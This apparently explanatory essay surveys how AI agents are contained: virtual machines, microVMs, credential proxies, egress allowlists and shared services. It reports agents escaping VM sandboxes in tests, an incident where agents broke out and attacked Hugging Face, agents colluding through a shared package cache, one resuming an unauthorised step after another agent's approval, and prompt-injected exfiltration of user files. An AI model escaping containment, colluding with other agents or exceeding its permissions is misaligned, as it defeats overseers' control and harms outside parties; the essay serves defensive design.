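A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. Code that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it has to exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that supplies the virtual disks and network cards, or in the part of the host kernel that supports the monitor. A microVM makes this harder by leaving out most of the virtual devices. Amazon's cloud division uses Firecracker, a monitor that runs microVMs, for its Lambda and Fargate services. Kata Containers runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine.

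Andronchik and Lokhmakov observed Firecracker making 13 kinds of system call to the host under both light and heavy workloads, while the container runtime made up to 62. Firecracker also reserves its memory at the start, which slows its first minutes but later protects it from other workloads on the same machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* found that Firecracker's performance held steady as more workloads were added, while gVisor and ordinary containers slowed down.

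But the ranking of microVMs over everything else is less tidy than this suggests. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked which of 14 features used in past kernel attacks and container escapes were reachable in each product:

| Product | Type | Reachable features, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 |
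| Daytona | Container | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 |

The table shows that two products of the same type can differ widely in how much they expose. It doesn't show that Arrakis is easier to escape from than a container, because a reachable feature isn't a working escape.

A lack of published flaws can also mislead. Libkrun has none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour because they found no sign that anyone had searched it systematically. They also found no fuzzing programme in Firecracker's public code, whereas gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. Firecracker has the small size Anderson wanted, but outsiders can see less of its testing than of gVisor's.

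#### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can reach only its own block of memory and the functions its host supplies, so if the host supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open any. Prasakis classes both WebAssembly and the Java virtual machine as boundaries inside a language runtime. Because such a boundary is within a single process, a flaw in the runtime may expose everything else in the process unless another sandbox surrounds it.

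WebAssembly suits a calculation or a small plug-in better than a coding agent, which relies on a shell and a full set of development tools. Only one of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists is built on WebAssembly, and it has no interactive shell.

### Speed, convenience and adoption

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends full virtualisation and argues that the delay it adds is often modest compared with the model's response time. Wang and Zheng argue that the delay does matter on a developer's own machine, where an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. If an agent runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new container that takes 300 ms to start, it spends 9 seconds of every minute waiting. With Sandlock's start-up time of 6 ms, it waits about 0.2 seconds.

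The disagreement mostly disappears if the agent uses one sandbox for a whole session, because the sandbox then starts only once. But files and secrets from earlier commands remain available to later ones. Narasimha suggests starting a pool of sandboxes in advance, which hides the startup delay but uses memory.

Convenience may matter more than speed. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that only 26 currently ran them in a sandbox, while 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The survey can't give a reliable rate for developers in general, because he recruited respondents through his own contacts and his university, and a third of them worked in security, where people might use sandboxes more than others do.

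Of the 33 people with sandbox experience, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found file sharing slow or difficult. These complaints follow from the isolation itself, because a sandbox that hides the developer's files, settings and network also hides things the agent needs.

Prasakis's own sandbox makes several exceptions to avoid this friction. It automatically gives the agent read and write access to the current folder, and makes any network port the agent opens available on the host. He lists the resulting risks, including that the agent could destroy the folder or offer a malicious service to the developer's machine. He has added these entries to *E* in the isolation claim so that people will use the sandbox at all, which is reasonable if they would otherwise run the agent without one.

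### The whole agent inside, or only its code

Anthropic has tried several arrangements of harness and sandbox. The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with storage that lasts for one session. The code has no access to the user's computer, so it can do little damage there, but Claude also can't work directly on the user's files. With this design, Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own systems and keep customers' sessions separate.

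Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine. It first relied on permission prompts. Anthropic later added the Seatbelt and bubblewrap sandbox so that commands could run inside it without approval, and reported in October 2025 that this had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in interruptions, not accidents. The reduction may still help, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less careful as the prompts mounted up. An 84% cut would turn 50 prompts into 8, but the figure doesn't measure whether developers read those 8 more carefully.

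Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead it to run one unsandboxed. The isolation claim can hold for commands inside the sandbox, but deciding which commands go inside is policy enforcement, with all the weaknesses of judging individual actions.

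Anthropic did not want such an exit in Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office workers, who can't be expected to understand shell commands. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only a settings folder and a folder chosen by the user. The user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. In the original version, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could grant an exception. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel, so they should hold even if Claude's code takes complete control of it.

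Anthropic then moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Before that, Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't tell the user what was wrong. Now Claude can still respond and help fix the fault, while the code it writes still runs in the virtual machine. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal, because the same file and network limits still apply to that code.

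Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs that supply extra tools to the agent, out of the virtual machine and onto the host. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break after updates, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs.

Anthropic's judgement seems right for the code that Claude writes, but the isolation claim no longer covers the harness or the local tool servers, and a harness can have flaws too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed a project's material before the user had agreed to trust the project. A sandbox around shell commands doesn't cover the harness's start-up. Anthropic had assumed that local settings were safe to read early, but later changed Claude Code to wait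 for the user's consent.

Moving the loop outside also improves security, because it puts the harness and its policy checks out of reach of the agent's code. Microsoft separated the harness from the agent's code in its Azure SRE Agent for this reason.

Red Hat, a business software company, sorted the arrangements into three modes after studying more than 20 products:

| Mode | What runs in the sandbox | Where Red Hat recommends it |
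|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole agent, with its tools and code | Developers' laptops and automated build systems, where the host holds real credentials |
| 2 | Tools and code, in disposable sandboxes run by a platform that keeps the agent loop elsewhere | Production systems and platforms with many customers |
| 3 | Only the code the agent generates, in a sandbox that the developer manages | A starting point for existing agents |

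Modes 2 and 3 both keep the agent loop outside the sandbox. They differ in who creates and removes the sandboxes and in how exposed the agent's credentials are. In mode 3, the agent process keeps full access to credentials and company systems, so Red Hat advises businesses to move on from it when their agents can reach production systems. Red Hat isn't a neutral judge of products, because it is adding NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox to its own products and presents it as suitable for all three modes. The classification is still useful without OpenShell.

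Cowork began in mode 1 and now looks more like mode 3. Under Red Hat's advice, this would be a step backwards for an agent that manages a company's servers. For a desktop assistant, the more immediate danger may be the code it runs on the user's files, and the virtual machine still confines that code.

NVIDIA observes that many products sandbox shell commands but not file-editing tools, start-up scripts or local tool servers, and it recommends sandboxing all of them. A developer who keeps any of these on the host should at least count them as part of the trusted computing base.

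### Whether virtual machines are still enough

A sandbox that held ordinary malware may not hold a model that is good at finding flaws in software. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, whose test found that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain such a model. Prasakis cites an actual incident in which an agent system at OpenAI escaped its sandbox and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

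The isolation claim holds only if the trusted computing base is sound, and this puts that condition in doubt. Virtual machines were good enough, even though people expected them to have flaws, because finding a new flaw took a skilled person a long time and few attackers would spend that effort on an ordinary target. The search takes much less effort with a capable agent, which is already running inside the virtual machine.

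Giving the agent less code to attack makes an escape harder but doesn't rule it out. An off-the-shelf virtual machine imitates a whole computer, and even a virtual display adds code that may contain a flaw. Firecracker omits most of this. A reader commenting under Schneier's post quotes the tester, who reports that the agent froze the machine when he ran it against Firecracker but did not escape. He thought it might have succeeded with more time. The freeze also matters, because a sandbox isn't meant to let its contents stop the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov record two Firecracker vulnerabilities published in 2026 that they class as escapes, although neither came with a demonstration of full control over the host.

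Another response is to patch quickly, which many products could do better. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always release a fix on the day they disclose a flaw, but products built on these engines can take much longer to adopt it. In May 2026, Arrakis was still using a version of Cloud Hypervisor that it had adopted 471 days earlier, and the default version of Firecracker in E2B's self-hosted product was 399 days old. Daytona, which uses containers, was up to date. A buyer who chose a microVM product for its stronger isolation could therefore have been running an engine with known flaws, while Daytona had already adopted the fixes for its own engine.

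Patching only removes flaws that someone has found and reported. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that the agent in Dinaburg's test found another way out after the host was updated. Patching is still worthwhile because known flaws are easier to exploit than new ones, but even on a patched system, it is no longer safe to assume that new flaws are rare and hard to find.

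The remaining option is to use several independent layers. If an agent can break one layer with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂, and the failures are independent, it breaks both with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Two layers that each fail one time in a hundred would fail together one time in ten thousand. Red Hat credits OpenShell with five layers of defence enforced by the kernel, including Landlock, seccomp, and user and network namespaces. These protect against different configuration mistakes, but they are not fully independent, because a serious flaw in the shared kernel could defeat several of them at once.

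Layers are closer to independent when they run on different software or different machines. Narasimha's design for server clusters puts generated code in gVisor or Kata, restricts its network traffic separately, and has the cluster's control server refuse forbidden changes. That server would still refuse them if the agent got around the gateway and used a stolen credential. Narasimha argues for this combination but reports no measurements of its benefit. The tester quoted under Schneier's post recommends similar precautions, plus a time limit for each agent and a fresh environment for each use. These additions give the agent less opportunity to search for a flaw and build on what it finds.

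How much isolation an organisation needs depends on the model. An ordinary virtual machine alone is no longer a safe choice for a model with strong hacking skills. But most failures so far have been simpler than a sandbox escape. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reviewed recent incidents and found that in most of them the agent had used network access it had been given, either deliberately or through a misconfiguration. At Anthropic, the virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp have held, and the failures came from parts the company had built around them. For many agents, shortening the list of permitted effects will probably prevent more harm than replacing a container with a microVM.

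## Letting an agent use credentials without holding them

A sandbox can contain every program an agent runs and still leave the user's accounts exposed. Suppose a developer puts a key to the company's code-hosting account inside a flawless virtual machine. Code in the virtual machine can't touch the host machine, but it can read the key, and the code-hosting service will accept the key from anyone who presents it. In the isolation claim, the list of permitted effects *E* now includes everything the key allows at the service. If a copy of the key gets out, it keeps working after the virtual machine is gone.

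Restricting the network doesn't fully prevent credential theft. Microsoft points out that a thief would often send a stolen credential to a place the agent has to reach anyway, such as GitHub.

Keys also get copied to many places. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a user pastes a key into a prompt, copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, stored notes, generated code and error messages, most of which are meant to keep information. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a skill (a reusable package of instructions and code for an agent) can expose a key just by printing it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of agents in a healthcare deployment, which found credentials in shell start-up files, workspace files and configuration files that any user of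 the machine could read.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the request seemed to come from the user, the agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 tries. All 25 used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general leak rate. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can prevent such a leak, through file boundaries and egress controls. File boundaries protect the credentials more completely, since egress controls have to let some traffic through. But much of an agent's work requires logging in, which it can't do with no credentials.

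### Possession and use

A program possesses a credential if it has the secret's value, which it can then copy, store or send. It can use a credential if it can get a request authenticated, which it can do without the value if another program adds it to the request.

The distinction between using a credential and holding it is older than AI agents. *CapSeal* (2026) notes that the secret managers businesses already run offer "use without export", which lets an application request an operation with a key without receiving the key. Those systems assume that the application is trustworthy. An agent that reads hostile text may not be, so the system that holds the secret also has to check what the agent asks to do with it.

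Usually a proxy outside the sandbox does both jobs. Deno, a company known for its JavaScript software, launched a version called Deno Sandbox in February 2026, which works as follows:

1. The developer registers a key and lists the hosts it is for, such as OpenAI's server.
2. The sandbox starts as a microVM. Where a program would normally find the key, it finds a placeholder, a string that no outside service accepts.
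3. The agent's code writes an ordinary request, with the placeholder where the key belongs, and sends it.
4. The request reaches the proxy, which checks the destination against the key's list of hosts.
5. If the host is on the list, the proxy swaps in the real key and forwards the request. A request to any other host never receives the key.

Existing programs work without changes because they treat the placeholder as they would a key. Willison (2026) found the same pattern in tokenizer, a project from the hosting company Fly, and in November 2026 he released his own sandboxes that can replace credentials in this way. Docker's *Security model* describes a proxy on the user's machine that adds credentials to requests leaving a microVM. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* runs in a separate container beside the agent's and also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. Deno announced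 in October 2026 that its team was joining the network company Cloudflare and that the service hosting its sandbox would close after six months.

The placeholder protects only the key. According to Deno's *Security* documentation, code in the sandbox can connect to any host unless the developer sets an allowlist. Without one, an agent could send a customer file anywhere.

A credential proxy has one advantage over policy engines that check tool calls. If an agent bypasses the proxy, it reaches the service with only a placeholder credential, which the service rejects, whereas an agent that bypasses a policy engine can act unchecked. The service's own login check thus helps meet Anderson's condition that the monitor must always be invoked, at least for actions that need the credential and as long as the agent has no other copy of it.

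Kenney and colleagues tested a proxy of this kind made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran 16 probes from inside its sandbox, and all 16 gave the result they had specified beforehand. A call to GitHub succeeded although the calling code had no credential. The key did not appear in the responses from three public services that return whatever they receive, in the sandbox's environment variables, or in the usual file locations. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have passed the leak tests. However, the test was small and run by the vendor, and it did not cover redirected requests or an approved server that an attacker had taken over.

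In the same test, one service rejected a request because it expected its key in the web address, but the proxy was configured to put it in a header. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work. Whoever runs a credential proxy has to configure it correctly for every service.

### One call, one destination, one operation, one use

Deno ties a key to a list of hosts and nothing narrower. While the sandbox runs, any code in it can make any request that the key permits at those hosts, as often as it likes. Microsoft wanted tighter limits for Azure SRE Agent, which had once arranged its own login when a credential expired. The agent's command-line tools still ask for authentication in their normal way, but they now receive a handle, a meaningless string that only the proxy can exchange for a credential. Microsoft puts four restrictions on each handle:

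| Restriction | Example | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Valid only for the upload of code that asked for it | Other code using it later in the session |
| One destination | Valid for one repository on GitHub | Sending the code to another repository or a public page |
| One operation | Valid for changing one branch | Administering the whole repository |
| One use | Expires when the request finishes | Repeating the request |

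If all four checks pass, the proxy adds a short-lived credential to the outgoing request. Credentials are also issued and renewed outside the virtual machine, so the agent no longer has a reason, or the means, to collect a replacement when one expires. In Microsoft's words, the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them".

Enforcing these restrictions is harder than enforcing a list of hosts, for which the proxy only has to read the address. To distinguish a change to one branch from a change to the repository's settings, the proxy has to recognize how GitHub represents each, and it needs similar logic for every other service. Microsoft describes the design but gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how precisely the proxy makes these distinctions.

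In a stricter arrangement, the agent neither holds the credential nor writes the request that uses it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a research system called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian that holds the credential then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation.

### Scope, lifetime and revocation

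Another approach is to give the code a weaker credential. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for secrets, and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session. Anthropic designed the token so that revoking it doesn't affect the user's own credentials. Code in the virtual machine could leak the token, but its reduced permissions and short lifetime limit the damage.

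Narrowing a credential is harder than it sounds, because the service decides what restrictions a credential can express. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The harness records this correctly, but the mail service only issues credentials that permit sending mail in general. If the agent then writes to Bob, the service checks the credential, finds it genuine and delivers the message. Let *P* be the set of effects the user approved, and let *M* be the credentials and checks that put the approval into practice. In simplified form, Zhou and Zhang require that

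Effects(*M*) ⊆ *P*.

The message to Bob is in Effects(*M*) but not in *P*, so the requirement fails even though every component worked correctly. When a service's permissions are this coarse, the proxy or another check has to enforce the remaining restrictions before the request reaches the service.

Limiting a credential's lifetime has a similar weakness. A thief can't use a token after it expires, but expiry depends on elapsed time, not on whether the task is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may still be valid after the task is complete, or may expire halfway through. Users who are asked to renew tokens more often get tired of the requests and then grant broad approvals, such as "remember my approval".

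*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents that ties access to the progress of the work. PORTICO grants access through handles to files and tools, but credentials raise the same problem of access that outlasts the need for it. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may reach at first, what else it may request, and which events end a grant. In the main example, an agent must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO issues handles for reading and editing that file, then cancels them once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself, because the model's claim that it has finished a subtask cannot end or extend a grant.

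Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. Both versions completed all ten tasks in one set. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In a scripted test of writing to files through old handles, PORTICO blocked all six writes and the other version blocked none. These results follow almost directly from the design, since the two versions differed only in revocation. They show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence of how often a real agent would misuse leftover access.

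Revocation also lowered the success rate. On coding tasks set in real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with 42 of 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and some agents didn't ask for a new one. PORTICO also doesn't remove what an agent has already read from the conversation, so the agent still has a file's contents after losing access to the file. By the same logic, it would still have a stored password it had read.

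Revoking a credential may not stop actions that an agent has already started with it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent places a job in another company's queue. The agent's operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. The job still runs, because the queue has already accepted it and doesn't check the token again. The agent may also have used the token to obtain other credentials that remain valid after the token is revoked.

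Shutting down everything the agent was connected to would stop its job, but it could also stop work that someone else had properly authorised on the same remote system. Zhu and Wang therefore propose revoking one source of authority at a time. The operator stops issuing new permissions from that source, and each service then sets a fence, a point after which it rejects any action that depends on the old authority. The services also account for jobs in transit between them. In their tests, which used no real outside services, an already scheduled action still took effect when the operator only cancelled the job or only stopped issuing new permissions, but adding the fence blocked it.

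The protocol needs cooperation from every service involved. If one of them can't report what it has accepted, Zhu and Wang's system returns "indeterminate" rather than assuming the work has stopped. Even full cooperation can't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation can prevent future reads of a document but can't recall a copy the agent has already sent.

### Misusing a credential without seeing it

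Nothing described so far prevents an agent from making a bad request through the proxy. If the proxy adds the database password to the agent's request, the agent can delete the database without knowing the password. The same is true of signing keys for payments.

Hardy (1988) described the general form of this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

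The user had no permission to change that file. The compiler's code for writing debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from the company, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

His remedy was the capability, which both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it would have nothing to pass to the compiler.

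An agent behind a credential proxy is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with its owner's authority on requests that other people's text may have shaped. Microsoft's handles resemble Hardy's capabilities in that each joins a destination to a permission. But Hardy's user chose which capability to hand over, whereas an agent's model often chooses both the destination and the operation. If a hostile web page has influenced that choice and the approved policy covers the operation, a request the user never wanted can still meet all four of Microsoft's restrictions.

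Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding their proxy, on a scale up to 25. The threat from secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection fell only to 12. The threat from credentials with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent whose token allows database writes can still make them through the proxy. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but their order is plausible because hiding a credential helps most against theft and does little to prevent misuse of the access it grants.

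Tool servers can create the same problem. Docker runs local servers on the host, outside the sandbox, and advises users to treat them as trusted. An agent in the sandbox can invoke their tools, which run with whatever access the host gives them.

Sharing an agent creates a problem closer to Hardy's. A whole team may use one Azure SRE Agent, so someone who can only view a system could ask the agent to change it. They could also teach the agent something that it stores in shared memory and applies later in an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts to reason. The agent must never have more authority than the caller, and the environment may limit it further. This protects users from one another, but it doesn't help when an administrator's agent makes an authorised change for a bad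 reason.

### Secrets in tool output

A credential proxy protects only the secrets registered with it. An agent may come across others, because logs and configuration files can contain passwords in plain text, and some legitimate commands return keys. Azure SRE Agent once saved a customer's credential with a note never to use it, but Microsoft observes that the note came too late because the model had already read the secret.

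*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* recommends that agent frameworks filter tool output, as Microsoft is now trying. Such a filter can remove only the credentials it recognises, and Kenney and colleagues warn that searching for known patterns can miss unfamiliar formats. Microsoft's filter also sits between the sandbox and the model, so code in the sandbox may already have the secret even if the model never reads it.

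### The proxy as a trusted component

Moving credentials out of the sandbox puts them all in the proxy, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. Most requests to outside services are encrypted, so a proxy that swaps placeholders for keys generally has to decrypt the requests and can then read everything in them. It also has to interpret requests that hostile code may have written. *Caging the Agents* notes that an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the proxy's interface but not to the raw credentials. This is safer than leaving the keys in a file where the attacker could find them, provided that the proxy has no flaw that leaks them.

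Proxies are also newer and less tested than the boundaries around them. Anthropic focused its review on the parts it had built itself, but its own proxy still failed in what the company calls its most consequential incident. The proxy approved requests to Anthropic's servers based only on their destination. It now forwards those requests only if they also carry the session's own token.

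## Network access and other permitted channels

Claude Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so Anthropic could not have fixed its proxy by blocking requests to them. Most useful agents depend on similar connections. The model usually runs on another company's computers, the code needs software packages, and the task may require looking something up. Each connection is a channel through which information can enter or leave the sandbox, and each permitted channel adds to the list of effects *E* that the isolation claim allows.

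Monitoring software also needs a permitted channel. When businesses evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also kept that software out. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

In October 2026, OpenAI removed live internet access from all training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's research systems cannot yet be fully isolated, because the tests need some outside links to run and to be monitored. These links carry measurements, logs and authentication, according to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu.

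### Four ways to control egress

Egress controls range from cutting the connection to reading each request:

| Arrangement | What the code can still do | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Return output and leave files behind | The sandbox's boundary, and care with whatever comes out |
| A saved copy of the web | Search and read the saved pages | The copy never contacting the live web on the code's behalf |
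| An allowlist of destinations | Anything those destinations offer | Every function at every destination being acceptable |
| A proxy that inspects requests | Send requests that fit the rules | The proxy recognising each operation, with no other route open |

Cutting off network access is the easiest policy to reason about, since nobody has to decide which requests are safe. It suits tasks whose materials a developer can supply in advance, such as running a set of tests. But it isolates only the code running in the sandbox. The harness still passes the output of each command to the model, and if the agent also has an email tool outside the sandbox, the model can email what it has read.

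A saved copy of the web allows more kinds of work. OpenAI's models now practise searching and browsing on real pages that the company has stored and indexed. This prevents code from leaking information through its page requests. If code can choose freely among *N* addresses on a server that someone else watches, each request can convey up to log₂ *N* bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 pages. With a saved copy, no outside server receives the request. The protection disappears if the service fetches missing pages from the live web, because it then forwards requests to outside servers. OpenAI's plan, published in August, barred high-risk workloads from the live internet and allowed live fetching for other research only case by case.

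An allowlist permits connections to named destinations and blocks the rest. It works well against addresses nobody has approved, such as the one in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but it doesn't control what the code does at an approved address.

An inspecting proxy can also let code read from a service without changing anything there, or check which account a request is for. As with credential proxies, someone has to specify how each service represents each operation. The proxy can check the form of a request more easily than its meaning, so it may allow a bug report that has customer records pasted into the text.

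Anthropic also inspects incoming traffic. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can check the results before the model reads them, and a small, fast model can do the checking. Anthropic accepts the delay because once hostile text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Permitting a destination and permitting what happens there

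Anthropic learned about the weakness of allowlists from an outside report on Cowork. Claude had followed hostile instructions, and files from a user's workspace were sent out of the sandbox to someone else's Anthropic account. The virtual machine was not breached, and the proxy correctly confirmed that the traffic was going to Anthropic's server. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not help, because they were not stolen.

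Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address permits every function available there. Let *D* be the set of approved destinations and *K* the set of credentials that code in the sandbox might present. If Ops(*d*, *k*) is the set of operations that destination *d* will perform for someone with credential *k*, the allowlist adds

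⋃ Ops(*d*, *k*), over all *d* ∈ *D* and *k* ∈ *K*,

to the permitted effects *E*. A developer who pictures only the user's own account is considering a single *k*. But *K* includes any credential the code can get hold of, whoever owns it.

Anthropic now requires the session's own token, which cuts *K* to one member for requests to its server. The new proxy also rejects requests that would make the server fetch material from elsewhere, which makes Ops smaller. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request's origin can be identified only there. At the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a check that runs inside it, whereas it would have to escape the virtual machine first to reach a check outside.

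An agent can have too much authority even when its account is checked. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) discusses a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The agent was using access it legitimately had, so checks on the destination and account would have passed. It needed a limit on whose reservations it could change, but the booking service didn't enforce one. CoSAI therefore separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there.

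The functions available at an approved destination can also change, so an allowlist entry can end up covering functions that didn't exist when someone reviewed it. Microsoft had to close this gap for outside tool servers.

CoSAI advises treating every permitted channel as a possible way for data to leave, including the agent's connection to its own model. Model providers also store files and search the web for their customers, so this connection carries a risk that is easy to overlook. NVIDIA's OpenShell addresses this risk by sending the agent's model requests to a server that the organisation controls.

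### Services that several sandboxes share

Many organisations run an internal store of software packages, so sandboxes can install what they need without contacting public sites. This shortens the allowlist to one internal entry. But the store usually has its own internet connection for downloading packages, and it keeps information after a sandbox is deleted.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents used a permitted package service to reach the internet and to communicate with each other.

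OpenAI had given the sandboxes in question no direct internet access, and it concluded that this restriction was not enough. To see why, draw each system as a point, with an arrow from *x* to *y* if *x* can make *y* send a request. Removing the arrow from the sandbox to the internet still leaves the path

sandbox → package store → internet.

The sandbox is then isolated only as long as the store does not relay requests, so the store is part of the trusted computing base, even if no one has examined it as such.

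OpenAI found that agents could leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw, using only the access it had granted for installing packages. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends that organisations separate authority to read from authority to write and govern "durable write paths". Docker sells sandboxes, but the advice makes sense whatever product a business uses, because agents that can only read a store can't leave messages in it.

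Read-only access may still leave a trace. If a package store downloads a package the first time anyone requests it, reading changes what the store contains, and another agent might notice. Giving each sandbox its own fixed copy of the packages removes this shared record but requires more storage and upkeep.

OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic from its research systems to a tightly controlled set of destinations, and it prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. Separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding server cluster enforce this. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent a workload or compromised service from changing its own network limits, and it monitors approved connections for signs of intrusion, leaks and unusual traffic volumes.

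OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that those sandboxes can still reach. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays in place when nobody is using it.

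Compromising a single workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet. This standard is stricter than having no direct connection, and engineers can check it one component at a time by assuming an attacker controls the component and looking for a path out. It doesn't cover two failures at once, though, and Constantin reports that in later tests OpenAI's agents combined several flaws to escape from microVMs.

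The August changes also left a gap. On 20 September, a model in training got online through a misconfigured name server, which translates web names into addresses, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. Name servers are easy to overlook because nearly every program uses one and few people think of them as a way to communicate. OpenAI then moved to a saved copy of the web. After testing the new arrangement, the company sent fixes to the developers of gVisor, Kata Containers, Docker's Moby and the Linux kernel.

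### Whether separate sandboxes keep agents apart

Agents without internet access may still be able to influence one another. Green (2026) raises this problem in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* Text an agent reads can change what it does next, so if one agent can write a document that another can read, the first may be able to direct the second, even if both sandboxes are sound.

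In the incident at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed the behavior of agents that read them. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green describes this as "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Here, one half is text that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. Green asks readers to imagine email, Slack or shared documents in place of the cache, and personal agents such as Meta's Muse in place of the training runs. He also mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though at the end of September he knew of no case outside testing.

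In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Together, the agents reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone.

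It is hard to say how much of this the messages caused, because some of the 700 might have attacked anyway and there was no comparison group that worked without messages. Individual cases provide clearer evidence. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted an approval. Other agents read the messages and declined to take part.

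There is a good case that sandboxing is enough if its designers choose the channels well. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so they didn't need a store they could all write to. If each agent had been given its own copy of the packages, it would have had nothing from the others to read. When agents must cooperate, designers can limit a channel to something narrower than free text. An agent that can send only a number from 1 to 10 may mislead the recipient, but it can't explain a new plan. Anthropic describes a less extreme version, in which a subordinate agent reads untrusted material and returns structured facts to the main agent instead of the raw text. The sandbox also still confines an agent that has come under hostile influence, so an agent that can edit only one folder can't damage anything outside it.

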